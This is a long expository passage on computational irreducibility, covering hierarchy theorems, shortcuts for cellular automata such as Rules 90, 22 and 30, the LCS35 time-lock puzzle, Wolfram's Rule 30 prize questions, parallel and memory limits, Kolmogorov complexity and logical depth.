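More is known about speed alone. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, shows that some problems really do need more time than others. Let f(ℓ) be a time limit of at least ℓ steps that a machine can count off as it runs. In the form that uses an improvement by F. C. Hennie and Stearns, the theorem guarantees a yes-or-no problem that a machine can solve in O(f(ℓ) log f(ℓ)) steps, but that no machine can solve in o(f(ℓ)) steps. The proof constructs a machine, D, that disagrees with every machine that is too fast:

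1. D receives the description of some machine M, followed by any amount of filler, making ℓ symbols in all.
2. D simulates M on this same input for f(ℓ) of M's steps. Keeping track of M and the time limit raises the cost to the order of f(ℓ) log f(ℓ).
3. If M finishes in time, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers "no".

Suppose a machine N always gave the same answers as D, in a time that grew strictly more slowly than f(ℓ). When D receives the description of N with enough filler for N to finish within f(ℓ) steps, D completes its simulation of N and gives the opposite answer. This contradicts the assumption, so no such N exists. With f(ℓ) = ℓ², this yields a problem that some machine solves in the order of ℓ² log ℓ steps, but that no machine solves in a time that grows more slowly than ℓ².

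The theorem is a rigorous relative of Wolfram's argument from equal sophistication, but it counts steps, and so it also limits how much anyone can speed up a universal computer. A universal machine with several tapes can run t steps of any other machine in the order of t log t steps, so it can run D in the order of f(ℓ)(log f(ℓ))² steps. If someone made the universal machine faster on all inputs by a factor that grew more quickly than (log f(ℓ))², it would solve D's problem in less time than the theorem allows. For a run of a trillion steps, the square of the logarithm is about 1,600, so up to a constant the theorem leaves room for a speed-up of that size. (The proof that Zwirn and Delahaye print loses one logarithmic factor, but the limit they state is correct.)

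The time hierarchy theorem also proves what the earlier argument about Rule 110 assumed, that some Turing machine computations have no exponential shortcut. It follows that no program can find a cell's colour for every starting row and every t in time polynomial in the length of the row's description and the number of digits of t.

All these limits concern the hardest inputs, but when a rule starts from one black cell, only n varies. Some sequences that depend only on n are provably hard to compute. One example is the sequence of D's answers when its inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But D was designed so that no fast program could solve it, and nobody has found anything similar in the pattern that Rule 30 or Rule 110 produces from a single cell.

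Sequences of this kind also show that a term can be slow to compute even if the earlier terms don't have to be computed first, a possibility Zwirn raised in 2013. Suppose the time limit is chosen so that, for infinitely many n, finding term n takes about 2ⁿ steps by any method. Listing all the terms up to that one takes about 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Skipping the earlier terms therefore gives at most about a twofold speed-up, although D can find term n without computing any of them.

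### Functions with no fastest program

Zwirn's definition refers to T\*, the running time of the fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program, even if one ignores constant factors. For any computable amount of speed-up, there is a function for which, given any program, another is faster by at least that amount on all but finitely many inputs. The speed-up can be exponential, so that if one program for the function takes T(n) steps, another takes at most log₂ T(n), a third at most log₂ log₂ T(n), and so on without end.

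The construction also defines f to differ from programs that are too fast. It puts all programs in a numbered list and uses a function h that grows extremely quickly. For each n in turn, it finds the lowest-numbered program i, with i no greater than n, that is still on the list and answers within h(n − i) steps on input n. It removes that program from the list and makes f(n) different from the program's answer. If no program qualifies, f(n) is 0.

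A program that computes f correctly can never leave the list. If it is number i, it must take more than h(n − i) steps for all but finitely many n, since each program ahead of it can be chosen in its place only once. Yet there are always faster ways to compute f. A program can store whether and when each of the first k programs leaves the list, and simulate only the later ones. The limits on these later programs are no greater than h(n − k), which is vastly smaller than h(n − i) when k is much larger than i. A larger k makes the computation faster still.

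These faster programs are longer because they store more facts, and no general method can find those facts. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, therefore describe the theorem as highly non-constructive. The theorem does not help anyone predict a particular system, but it does mean that there may be no fastest method.

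Zwirn avoids the difficulty by considering only functions that have a fastest program up to a constant factor, and expects most natural problems to be of this kind. Leonid Levin proved that such a program exists for a wide class of problems in which checking an answer is easier than finding it, but there is no obvious way to check a row of Rule 30 without recomputing it. Zwirn also argues that every program that writes out n rows of a non-trivial elementary automaton needs on the order of n² steps, which direct simulation achieves. This shows that there is a fastest program for writing out all n rows, but not that there is one for computing row n alone. Programs for row n alone could conceivably take on the order of n^1.5, n^1.25, n^1.125 steps and so on, approaching the 2n + 1 steps needed to write the row without any of them being the fastest.

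### Adding up step counts

Gorard (2023), in *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility*, defines irreducibility by comparing the number of steps a whole computation needs with the number its parts need. If the shortest computation from state X to state Y takes 6 steps and the shortest from Y to state Z takes 4, the whole computation is irreducible when no method gets from X to Z in fewer than 10. If the shortest method takes 7, the computation is reducible, and the difference of 3 measures how reducible it is. Similarly, the shortest distance by road between two towns is never greater than the distance by way of a third, and the two are equal only if the third town lies on a shortest route.

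Gorard expresses this in category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. In one category, the objects are the complete states of a Turing machine and the arrows are the computations between them. In another, the objects are step numbers and the arrows are the intervals between them. A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves the way arrows combine. The map from computations to intervals is a functor if the step counts of successive computations always add up exactly, and any reducibility shows up as a departure from this. Gorard also extends the idea to systems in which a state can have several successors, asking whether the amounts of computation in separate branches add up when the branches run side by side. Irreducibility within branches is independent of irreducibility in how they combine, so easily predictable branches can form a system whose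 branching has no shortcut.

Gorard's approach assigns a number to any finite stretch of a computation, whereas Zwirn's definition applies only as n grows without limit. But Gorard's starting definition has a weakness that Zwirn and Delahaye were trying to avoid. If a machine computes f(i) for a fixed input i in n steps, the computation is reducible if any other machine computes f(i) in fewer. The other machine can print a stored answer, so every computation that takes longer than writing its result is reducible. Requiring one machine to handle all inputs would rule out stored answers, but the linear speed-up theorem would then make most long computations reducible by a constant factor. Gorard also considers only one-tape machines, because they can imitate the others in at most the square of the time, but that loss is as large as the best possible shortcut for Rule 30.

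Gorard illustrates the definition with a Turing machine that has two internal states and two symbols, and concludes from its first four steps that the computations shown are irreducible because their step counts add up. But the step counts of any deterministic machine add up. Proving irreducibility requires showing that no other machine needs fewer steps. Gorard also asserts that a diagonal argument easily proves that every computation by a universal (Turing-complete) system is irreducible. The slowed-down universal computer, which spends most of its time counting, is a counterexample. The diagonal argument does prove the limit on speeding up an efficient universal machine on all inputs.

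### Trying to outrun small machines

Zenil and colleagues also want a notion that applies to a single fixed input. They point out that the usual measures of complexity describe how running time grows with the length of the input, so those measures can't classify one machine with one starting state, even though Wolfram's question still seems to apply to it. To investigate experimentally, they ran all 2,985,984 Turing machines of a certain type with three internal states and two symbols on 21 inputs, for up to 1,000 steps each. Where a machine had not finished, a program that looks for formulas in sequences of whole numbers tried to predict the missing output, running time and tape use from the machine's other results.

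Removing duplicates left 1,684 machines to test. After a second attempt with longer runs, the program had failed to complete the sequences of only eight machines, or 0.47%. The longest of these runs took 894,481,409 steps. Most machines this small are therefore easy to outrun, at least on the inputs tested, though a formula that fits 21 values may fail on the next one.

The eight failures are weaker evidence of irreducibility than they look. One machine's outputs begin 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, 2796223. Zenil and colleagues attribute the prediction program's failure here to the rapid growth of the numbers, but the numbers follow a clear pattern in base 2. The first is 10101, which is two copies of 10 followed by one 1. The third is four copies of 10 followed by three 1s, and the fifth is eight copies followed by five 1s. Each output in between is the previous one with another 1 at the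 end. All eleven outputs that Zenil and colleagues print follow this pattern, so if it continues, anyone can write down a later output without running the machine. The program received the numbers in base 10, and Zenil and colleagues found in other cases that converting outputs to base 10 could hide a simple pattern.

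## Shortcuts found in simple systems, and the open case of Rule 30

Finding one program is enough to prove that a system has a shortcut, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible program. Several automata with intricate patterns do have shortcuts, for different reasons.

### Rule 90 and binary digits

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. If black counts as 1 and white as 0, the new value is the sum of the two neighbours modulo 2 (the remainder after division by 2). Each entry in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, so the Rule 90 pattern from one black cell is Pascal's triangle with the odd entries black and everything else white.

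Entry k in row n of Pascal's triangle, counting from 0, is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things from n. Nersissian (2026) uses this in *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* to give a formula for any cell. In row n, the cell x places to the right of the centre is C(n, (n + x)/2) modulo 2 if n + x is even, and 0 if n + x is odd.

Binomial coefficients soon become enormous, but a theorem that Édouard Lucas published in 1878 shows whether one is odd without calculating it. C(n, k) is odd exactly when n, written in base 2, has a 1 in every place where k has a 1. For the centre of row 1000, n = 1000 and k = 500. The coefficient is even because 500 has a 1 in the 16s place, where 1000 has a 0.

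| Number | In base 2 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1111101000 |
| 500 | 0111110100 |
| 520 | 1000001000 |

In binary, 500 has a 1 in the sixteens place, where 1000 has a 0, so C(1000, 500) is even and the centre cell is white. Symmetry gives the same result, because the centre's two neighbours always match, making the centre white in every row after the first. For the cell forty places to the right, k = (1000 + 40)/2 = 520. Both 1s in 520 match 1s in 1000, so that cell is black. Direct simulation takes 1,002,000 look-ups to reach row 1000, whereas this test compares ten pairs of digits.

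A related shortcut works from any starting row. After two steps of Rule 90, a cell's value is the sum of the cells two places to its left and right, because its own old value enters the sum twice and cancels. After four steps it is the sum of the cells four places away, after eight steps eight places away, and so on through the powers of 2. Since 1000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six passes along the row give the same result as 1000 single steps.

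### Shortcuts in less obvious places

Rule 90 is easy to shorten because it only adds. Rule 22 turns a cell black when exactly one of the three cells in its window is black, so it isn't purely additive. Three black cells give white, where addition modulo 2 would give black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz, 2026) nevertheless gives an exact formula for Rule 22's pattern from a single black cell. In every even-numbered row of that pattern, the black cells are at least four places apart. One step later, each has grown into a block of three. At the next step, each block vanishes and leaves a black cell two places to either side of its centre, except where two blocks would produce the same cell and cancel. Two steps of Rule 22 therefore act like one step of Rule 90 on a grid with double spacing, so row 1000 of Rule 22 is row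 500 of Rule 90 with the cells twice as far apart.

This shortcut depends on the starting row as much as on the rule. If the row contains black cells close together, the blocks interfere and the formula no longer applies. Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz have no such formula for Rule 30, which differs from Rule 22 by only one term when both are written algebraically.

A pattern can also look disordered and still have a shortcut. Wolfram points out that the powers of 3, written one below another in base 6, form a cellular automaton with six colours. Multiplying by 3 replaces each digit with 3 if it is odd or 0 if it is even, then adds half of the original digit to its right, rounded down. The total never exceeds 5, so no carry travels any further. For example, 81 is 213 in base 6, and the rule turns it into 1043, which is 243. The rows look complicated, but a program can reach 3ⁿ by repeated squaring,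 with about log₂ n multiplications instead of n. This works because multiplication is associative, so the program can group the factors in any way. Wolfram knows of nothing similar for Rule 30, though he allows that someone might connect the rule to a structure of this kind.

### A shortcut that depends on a secret

Repeated squaring can itself be hard to shorten if a program keeps only the remainder on division by some number N. Take N = 33 and start from 2. The first squarings give 4 and 16. The next gives 256, which leaves remainder 25, and then 625, which leaves 31. Ten squarings in all produce

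4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16.

The repetition soon becomes obvious when N is small, but when N has hundreds of digits, the sequence may run longer than anyone could observe before it repeats. Each squaring also seems to need the result of the one before.

Someone who knows the factors of N can skip almost all the work. Since 33 = 3 × 11, by Euler's theorem 2 raised to the power (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 33, so multiples of 20 in the exponent can be ignored. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1024, and 1024 = 51 × 20 + 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

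In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed using this difference to send messages into the future. In a time-lock puzzle, a message is encrypted with the result of a very long run of squarings. The puzzle's creator knows the factors and can calculate the result quickly, but everyone else has to do the squarings. Rivest published one such puzzle, LCS35, in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings modulo a 616-digit number, and he expected it to take about 35 years, allowing for faster computers.

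Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after about three and a half years of computation on a desktop machine. A group led by Simon Peffers was then a few weeks from finishing a roughly two-month run on specialised hardware. Both carried out all of the nearly 80 trillion squarings and saved time only by doing each one faster. Someone who knew the two prime factors would have needed only about 2,100 squarings.

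The LCS35 sequence always had a shortcut by any definition that asks whether a fast program exists, because a short program containing the two primes would have found the answer at once. People outside the laboratory didn't have that program. The sequence may be harder to shorten if the program has to work for every N, given only N itself, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard or that a shortcut would require the factors. Outsiders' twenty years of step-by-step work was not evidence that every step was necessary.

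### Storing results for reuse

Some shortcuts need only a repeating pattern, not algebra. In 1984 Bill Gosper published a method, now called Hashlife, for the Game of Life, John Conway's two-dimensional automaton. Hashlife works on squares of cells, but it is easier to follow on a single row.

In an elementary automaton a cell affects only its immediate neighbours at each step, so a block of 8 cells determines its own middle 4 cells two steps later, whatever lies outside it. A one-dimensional version of Hashlife finds them as follows:

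1. Divide the 8 cells into three overlapping blocks of 4. Each determines its middle 2 cells one step later, which gives 6 cells.
2. Divide those 6 cells into two overlapping blocks of 4. Each determines its middle 2 cells after one more step, which gives the 4 cells wanted.
3. Store the answer in a table under the contents of the original 8 cells. If the same block turns up again, anywhere and at any time, look the answer up.

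The program builds blocks of 16 cells from blocks of 8 in the same way and advances them four steps at once. It advances blocks of 32 by eight steps, and so on. If a pattern contains only a few kinds of block at each size, each doubling adds only a few calculations, so the program can reach step 2ᵏ with work proportional to k.

Chaotic patterns repeat much less, but short blocks still have to recur in any long pattern, because there are only 2ʷ different blocks of w cells. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (2025), Natal and Al-saadi used this recurrence to speed up every one-dimensional automaton. Wolfram had thought that storing results would not speed up Rule 30 significantly, because all blocks seem to occur about equally often.

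Look-up tables combine several steps of a rule into one. Under Rule 30, for instance, the seven cells 0011010 become 11001, then 011, then 1. A table that lists the final result for all 2⁷ = 128 patterns of seven cells therefore advances the automaton three steps with one look-up per cell. In general, a table for k steps of an elementary rule needs an entry for each of the 2²ᵏ⁺¹ patterns of 2k + 1 cells. A program that uses it computes only every kth row, so it needs about n²/k look-ups to reach row n.

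A larger k reduces the number of look-ups but makes the table take much longer to build. Natal and Al-saadi choose the k at which building the table and doing the look-ups take equal time. This k grows like log n and is about 14 for a million rows. The total time is then O(n²/log n), and the table takes up memory of order n²/(log n)³. A smaller table would give the same growth rate in time. With k equal to half of log₂ n, the table has only about 2n entries and the number of look-ups is still of order n²/log n.

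The method resembles the linear speed-up theorem, with blocks that grow as n grows. As Natal and Al-saadi acknowledge, it also relies on the convention that a computer can look up an entry in one unit of time, however long the entry's address is. If the machine had to handle the 2k + 1 digits of the address one at a time, the method would save no time.

On real computers, the lookup-table method is slower than a simpler technique for any reasonable number of rows. Wolfram's software packs many cells into each machine word and updates them together with a few logical operations, which is several times faster than looking up entries scattered through a large memory. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that a table for 27 steps would overtake this technique after about 60 years on their processor. The table would have 2⁵⁵ one-bit entries and fill 4.5 petabytes.

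### The third prize question

Wolfram's three prize questions of 2019 concern the centre column of the pattern that Rule 30 produces from one black cell. The first is whether the column never settles into a repeating cycle. The second is whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run; among the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black. The third is whether finding the nth cell must "require at least O(n) computational effort".

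"At least" calls for Ω(n) rather than O(n), and Nersissian writes it that way. Wolfram's formal version also differs slightly from the question in words. It states that no machine gives the correct cell for every n while its effort divided by n stays below some fixed bound. Suppose someone found a program that takes 5n steps and proved that nothing is faster. The answer to the question in words would be yes, because the work grows in proportion to n, but the formal statement would be false, because 5n divided by n is always 5. The two versions agree about any program that takes substantially fewer than n steps. Neither rules one out, because the program receives n as a string of only about log₂ n digits.

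Neither version is about whether direct simulation is the best possible method. Direct simulation needs on the order of n² look-ups, and a program that took n^1.5 steps would be a large shortcut but would leave the prize question open. Even a proof that the answer is yes would not establish irreducibility in the sense of "no substantial shortcut". Wolfram calls the choice of O(n) somewhat arbitrary, but there is a natural reason for it. The automaton updates all its cells at once, so it reaches row n in n steps. A program that needed fewer than n steps would take fewer steps than Rule 30 itself, even though it handled one cell at a time.

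In 2019 Wolfram knew of no method that takes n^γ steps for any γ below 2, and said that even getting below n² would be a nice partial result. Natal and Al-saadi's method gets below n² if a look-up counts as one step. But it saves only a logarithmic factor, and log n grows more slowly than any power of n, so the method still takes more than n^1.99 steps for large enough n.

All three questions were still open in October 2026, each with a $10,000 prize, according to *Rule 30: One Black Cell* (2026), the website of an independent project on the first question.

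### What the 2026 papers prove

A yes to the third question would imply a yes to the first. If the centre column eventually repeated with some period, a program could find the nth cell by dividing n by the period and using the remainder to look up the value, which takes far fewer than n steps.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column can become constant, the simplest kind of repetition, if the starting row has at least one black cell but only finitely many. The proof computes Rule 30 sideways, from right to left. A cell's new value is its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is black, so the other three values determine the left neighbour's. If the centre column stays white forever, the right half of the starting row therefore determines the whole left half. Unless the row is entirely white, that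 left half has black cells at every odd distance from the centre beyond a certain point. If the column stays black, they lie at every even distance instead. Both cases require infinitely many black cells.

Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column of such a pattern can become periodic, and another of her theorems rules out a column that eventually turns all black. Condrey's result leaves open every period of two or more, and it doesn't directly address how much computation a cell requires.

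More is known about diagonals. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* gives formulas for those parallel to the right-hand edge of the pattern. In row n, for example, the cell seven places in from that edge is black when an odd number of the binomial coefficients C(n + 10, 14), C(n + 1, 9) and C(n, 16) are odd. In row 1000 only the second is odd, so the cell is black. This diagonal repeats every 32 rows, and 1000 = 31 × 32 + 8, so the cell has the same colour as its counterpart in row 8, which is quick to compute by hand.

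Each diagonal thus has a shortcut like Rule 90's once someone has its formula. But the centre cell of row n lies n places in from the edge, so the centre column moves to a deeper diagonal in every row and needs a new formula each time. The formulas grow quickly, from 105 terms for the 20th diagonal to 64,939 for the 44th, before any compression. The periods grow too. Nersissian proved that the diagonal through the centre of row n always has a period of more than n/2, and the website's project found that the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows.

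These numbers don't show that the centre cell is hard to compute. At most n + 1 terms of the formula can affect that cell, and there may be a way to find its value without writing the formula out. Nersissian offers neither a faster way to compute the centre column nor a lower bound on the work required.

The left side of the pattern settles into stripes, and Wolfram measured the boundary of the striped region moving left by about a quarter of a cell per row. Even if a program could fill in that region without computing it, it would avoid only about 30% of the look-ups in the diamond of cells that can influence the centre, and the work would still grow as n².

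One result excludes a class of very simple shortcuts. A finite automaton with output reads the digits of n once and then gives an answer, using a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Such automata can generate some sequences that never repeat, such as the column next to the centre of Rule 150. Counting the starting row as the first, the nth cell in that column is black when n in base 2 ends in an odd number of zeros. Nersissian examined the first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's centre column and proved that any such automaton that generates the column by reading n from its last binary digit to its first needs at least 8,191 states. The proof does not rule out a larger automaton.

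### Forty years without a shortcut

Most of the evidence that Rule 30 has no shortcut is that people have failed to find one. Wolfram has applied many statistical tests to the centre column and tried to train neural networks to predict it, without success. These failures are some evidence, because a strong regularity would probably have shown up. But a sequence can pass statistical tests and still have a shortcut. The binary digits of π pass, and in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute one without computing all the earlier ones, which most people had assumed was impossible.

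In October 2026, AI models found an unexpected shortcut for a much more widely studied problem, 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Around 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed that every method needs exponential time, and this Exponential Time Hypothesis became a standard assumption in proofs that other problems are hard. An OpenAI model refuted it. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic separately published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm one of its Claude models had found. The exponent in that algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n.

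Researchers took a quarter of a century to find an algorithm of this kind for 3-SAT, even though far more people had looked for faster ways to solve it than have looked for a shortcut in Rule 30. The lack of a known shortcut for Rule 30 is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

### Many processors

Parallel processors can shorten the time without reducing the total work. With one processor per cell, a computer reaches row n of any elementary automaton in n rounds instead of n² successive look-ups, which is as fast as the automaton. To be faster than the automaton, it would need far fewer than n rounds. This is possible for Rule 90, because each processor can apply the digit test to its own cell without waiting for the others.

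Computer scientists call a problem efficiently parallel if a number of processors polynomial in the input length n can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. These problems form the class NC, which lies within P, the class of problems that a single processor can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it and the translation is easy to do in parallel. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give fast parallel methods for every problem in P.

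Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given cell is black after t steps from a given starting row, where t is at most polynomial in the length of the row. The proof depends on their efficient translation of Turing machines into Rule 110, because the earlier translation could have required far more steps than the problem allows.

So if P and NC are different, no polynomial number of processors can in general skip most of Rule 110's steps. Most researchers expect that they are, but the question is open. The definition of NC also ignores the distance between processors. In three-dimensional space, n processors of fixed size take up a region at least on the order of n^(1/3) across, and the time a signal needs to cross it is proportional to that width. For large n this time is longer than any fixed power of log n, so some problems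 in NC have fast parallel methods that no physical machine could run at full speed.

P-completeness is unlikely to settle the prize question about Rule 30, because it concerns problems with very many possible inputs of each length, whereas the centre column has only one cell for each n. Jin-Yi Cai and D. Sivakumar proved in the 1990s that no problem with so few "yes" cases can be P-complete, under the usual kind of translation between problems, unless a computer can solve every problem in P with memory proportional to log n, which hardly anyone expects. If the centre column does resist parallel computation, proving it will probably require another method.

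### Little memory

Simulating Rule 110 with memory proportional to log n would also be a remarkable saving, but P-completeness makes it equally unlikely, because every problem in P could then be solved in logarithmic memory. Smaller savings remain possible. Williams proved in 2025 that t steps of computation can be simulated with memory of order √(t log t), though this brings no improvement for elementary automata.

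The theorem also implies that some problems can be solved with memory proportional to the input length ℓ but take almost ℓ² steps on any machine with several tapes. Suppose such machines could solve every problem that needs only this much memory in ℓ^1.9 steps. Williams's method would then solve them all with memory of about ℓ^0.95, apart from a logarithmic factor. This would contradict the space hierarchy theorem, the counterpart for memory of the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some of these problems can't be solved with substantially less memory than ℓ. The same argument works for every exponent below 2.

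Direct simulation of Rule 30 uses resources in this proportion when it advances a row of n cells by n steps. Williams proved that some problems of this kind cannot be solved much faster, but nobody has proved that Rule 30 is one of them.

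## Short programs with long outputs: Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth

Nobody knows the minimum time a computer needs to find row n of Rule 30, but the program that finds it can be short. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently founded the theory of program length in the 1960s. Its main result for a deterministic system is that a program for the whole history need only be slightly longer than a description of the rule, the starting state and the number of steps.

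### The shortest program

In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal computer U is

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x },

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits. In the standard version no program is the beginning of another, so U can tell where one program ends and the next begins.

Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* points out that a million 1s in a row have about the same complexity as the number 1,000,000, since the rest of the program only has to print that many 1s and stop. No string needs a program much longer than itself, because a program can store the string's n bits and print them, using on the order of log n extra bits to mark where the string ends.

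A part can be more complex than the whole. A short program can print all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits by counting, but printing just one of them usually takes a program of about 1,000 bits, because the program has to specify which string to print.

The proof is by counting. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 programs shorter than k bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2ᵏ strings have complexity below k. If k = n − p, then fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵖ of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits have complexity below n − p, which is fewer than one in 2ᵖ. With p = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A long run of coin tosses will therefore almost certainly be incompressible, or "algorithmically random", meaning that no program for it is much shorter than the run.

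By this standard the Rule 30 pattern isn't random, however random it looks. Wolfram dislikes the standard because it rules out anything that a simple rule produces, including a sequence he considers "at least as random as anything we see in nature". The disagreement is mostly about what "random" means. Statistical tests detect particular kinds of regularity, whereas K accounts for every regularity a program could exploit, even one that takes a billion years to compute.

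Replacing U with another universal computer V changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Some program of q bits makes V imitate U. Putting that program in front of the shortest U-program for x gives a V-program for x, so K(x) on V is at most K(x) on U plus q. The same argument works in the other direction, with a different constant. Zwirn and Delahaye compare choosing the computer to choosing the zero of a temperature scale.

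Rule 30 illustrates what the constant covers. Wolfram's command for producing the pattern is fewer than 40 characters long because his software has a built-in function for cellular automata. In a language without one, a programmer has to write out the loops, which takes a few hundred bytes. The difference is the same for a thousand rows as for a billion. For short strings, though, the constant can dominate the measured complexity. Someone could design a universal computer that prints all of *Romeo and Juliet* in response to a one-bit program, so the theory is informative mainly about objects that are long or keep growing.

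### Why nobody can compute K

Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every x. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order of length, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The counting argument guarantees that such a string exists. But if the routine for computing K were 100,000 bits long, the second program would be only slightly longer, and it would print a string whose shortest program is supposed to be longer than a million bits. If the routine were longer than a million bits, a larger threshold would produce the same contradiction.

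We can still compute upper bounds on K(x). *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the usual method, which runs all programs in parallel and records the shortest one that has produced x so far. The shortest length found eventually falls to K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet produce x, and the halting problem prevents anyone from ruling that out.

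A similar argument limits what can be proved about K. Instead of computing K, the program searches all the proofs in some formal system for a proof that a particular string has complexity above a given threshold, and prints that string if it finds one. If the system proves only true statements and the threshold is well above the program's length, the search can never succeed, because printing the string would show that its complexity is below the threshold. Coin tossing almost always produces highly complex strings, but no proof in the system can show that any particular one has complexity above the threshold.

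Ordinary compression software also gives only an upper bound on algorithmic complexity, which can be far above the true value. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Cellular Automaton Compressibility*, the compressed length of the Rule 30 pattern grows rapidly with the number of steps. The software does not find the short program that generated the pattern, so compressed length is a bad approximation to the algorithmic complexity of Rule 30, although the accompanying text treats compression as a good approximation in general.

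### The bound on histories

For any deterministic system with a computable rule, a program for the history up to step t can be put together as follows:

1. Write a simulator, which takes a rule, a starting state and a number of steps.
2. Append the shortest program for the rule, then the shortest program for the initial state, then the shortest program for the number t. No markers are needed between them, because each program shows where it ends.
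3. The simulator runs these three programs, applies the rule t times and writes out every state on the way.

Adding up the lengths gives

K(history to step t) ≤ K(rule) + K(initial state) + K(t) + c,

where the constant c is the length of the simulator. K(t) is never much more than log₂ t, and for a round number such as 10⁹ it can be less.

A matching lower bound holds because a short program can recover both the initial state and t from the history, by reading the first state and counting the states. For a fixed rule, the history therefore has the same Kolmogorov complexity as the initial state and t together, up to a constant.

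The upper bound also holds for the state at step t alone, since the simulator can print only that state. The lower bound fails for a single state because some rules erase information. Rule 0, for example, turns every cell white, so even a complicated starting row becomes trivial after one step.

This makes K a poor substitute for entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. Aaronson's *The First Law of Complexodynamics* considers billiard balls that start in a simple arrangement and become visibly more disordered as they move. If they obey a deterministic law, the complexity of their arrangement can grow only like log t, far more slowly than the disorder seems to. Aaronson suggests either adding randomness to the law or counting only programs that finish quickly.

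### One billion rows from one black cell

The Rule 30 pattern down to row one billion has (10⁹ + 1)² cells, or about 10¹⁸. At one bit per cell, it would fill 125 petabytes. A program of a few hundred bytes can generate all of it. The rule table takes up eight bits of that program, and the row number takes up at most about 30, plus a few more to mark its end. An array of that size can be coloured in about 2 to the power 10¹⁸ ways, and fewer than 2²⁴⁰⁰ of these have a program shorter than 300 bytes.

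Running the program directly takes about 10¹⁸ updates, or 32 years at a billion updates a second. A program that outputs only the last row, which has about two billion cells, is about as short.

A longer program can save some time, but it has to be much longer. It could store row m and start from there, which would add about 2m bits to its length and leave about n² − m² of the n² updates to do. To halve the work for row one billion, it would have to store row 707,000,000, which takes 1.4 billion bits. Storing row one billion itself would take only 600 million more bits.

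### A random start

If Rule 30 runs for a million steps on a ring of 1,000 cells, with each cell's starting colour chosen by a coin toss, the history contains about 10⁹ bits. By the bound, a program for it needs about 1,000 bits for the starting colours and 20 for the number of steps, plus a fixed number of bits for the rule and simulator. On a computer with cellular automata built in, the total is little more than 1,000 bits. With a 300-byte simulator, it is about 3,400 bits, which is about 300,000 times shorter than the history.

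With a probability above 99.9%, the starting row has a complexity of at least 990 bits. Any program that produces the history also produces the starting row, so the history's complexity cannot be much lower. A program can use the deterministic law to compute the later rows, but it must still specify the starting row.

Chance in the law itself would change the total. Suppose that at every step a random device picks one of the 1,000 cells and reverses its colour. Each choice carries about ten bits of information, and anyone with the rule can read it off by comparing two successive rows. A million steps then add about ten million bits, roughly 10,000 times as much as the starting row. (Quantum outcomes might have a similar effect on a program for the actual universe.)

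### Logical depth

K ignores running time, so it gives almost the same value to the billionth row of Rule 30 as to a solid black row of the same width. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which distinguishes such objects if the slow program has no quick substitute. An object's logical depth is roughly the time its shortest program takes to produce it. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett describes it as the plausible number of computational steps in the object's causal history.

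The rough version is fragile because a program one bit longer than the shortest might run a billion times faster, and then it would be odd to say that the object needed a long computation. In Bennett's full definition, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Bennett returned to the subject in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), which treats those s bits as s ad hoc assumptions that anyone who claims the object arose quickly has to make.

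Random strings are shallow, because the program that stores and prints them runs quickly and can't be made much shorter. A row of zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. Bennett suggested that the second million digits of π might be deep, since they look random and have a short program but, as he put it, no known program that is both small and fast. They were a weak candidate, because algorithms that use fast multiplication compute π in time that grows only somewhat faster than the number of digits, and a modern computer produces the first two million in seconds.

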